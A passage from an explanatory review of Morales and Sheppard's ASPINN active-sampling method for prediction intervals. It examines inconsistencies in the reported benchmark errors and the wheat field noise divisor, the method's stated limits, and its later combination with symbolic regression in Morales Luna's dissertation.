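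On hetero, the fitted formula had an average squared error of 1.24, which is also closer to the value for a variance (about 1.6) than for a standard deviation (about 3.5). On cosqr, the error was 0.23, between the corresponding values for that problem. The fitted formula for cosqr also ranges from about −1 to 1, while the printed mean, 10 + 5cos(x²/5), ranges from 5 to 15. These mismatches don't affect the ranking of the methods, since all of them used the same data, but someone who rebuilt the problems from the printed definitions would probably get different scores.

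The wheat field is the least certain of the four because the paper gives two divisors for its noise, 150 in the main text and 1,500 in the appendix. The conference poster by Morales and Sheppard also has 150. If the divisor is 150 and the noise term is a standard deviation, the mean ideal width is about 4.9. ASPINN's area of 496.9 corresponds to an average distance of 9.9, twice that width. With a divisor of 1,500, the distance would be twenty times the ideal width.

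Either figure is strange, because the true mean yield in this simulation never exceeds 13. The intervals may have been very poor throughout, with so few measurements and new rainfall each season. Or the program may have summed the distances at the six fertilizer rates without dividing by six. The average would then be 1.7, about a third of the ideal width for a divisor of 150, which is in line with the other problems.

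### Limits and later use

Morales and Sheppard name two limits of ASPINN. One is noise with several peaks. To handle it, they suggest using a network that outputs several intervals and adapting Q to match. They note that the sampling method doesn't depend on DualAQD.

The other limit is the number of input variables, because ASPINN evaluates every candidate location and stores a covariance for every pair. The 500 candidates of cosqr need 250,000 entries, but a grid of 100 values for each of four variables would have 100 million candidates and need 10¹⁶ entries. On the wheat field, ASPINN avoided this growth only because it searched along one variable, the fertilizer rate.

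As of May 2026, a university research database listed 13 citations of Morales and Sheppard's conference paper. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The main later use is in Morales's own dissertation, where Morales Luna combined ASPINN with symbolic regression, a technique that searches for a formula to describe the data. After five rounds, the search had found formulas of the right form for all three one-dimensional problems, but by the tenth round its formulas for cos and cosqr no longer had the right form. From round 20 onwards, it found the right form in every reported round.

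By round 50 the formula for cos was 10.055 − 5.005 sin(0.999x + 12.997), nearly identical to the true mean, 10 + 5cos(x + 2). Morales Luna did not run the search on data chosen by the other methods, so the formulas may have settled just because there were more data.
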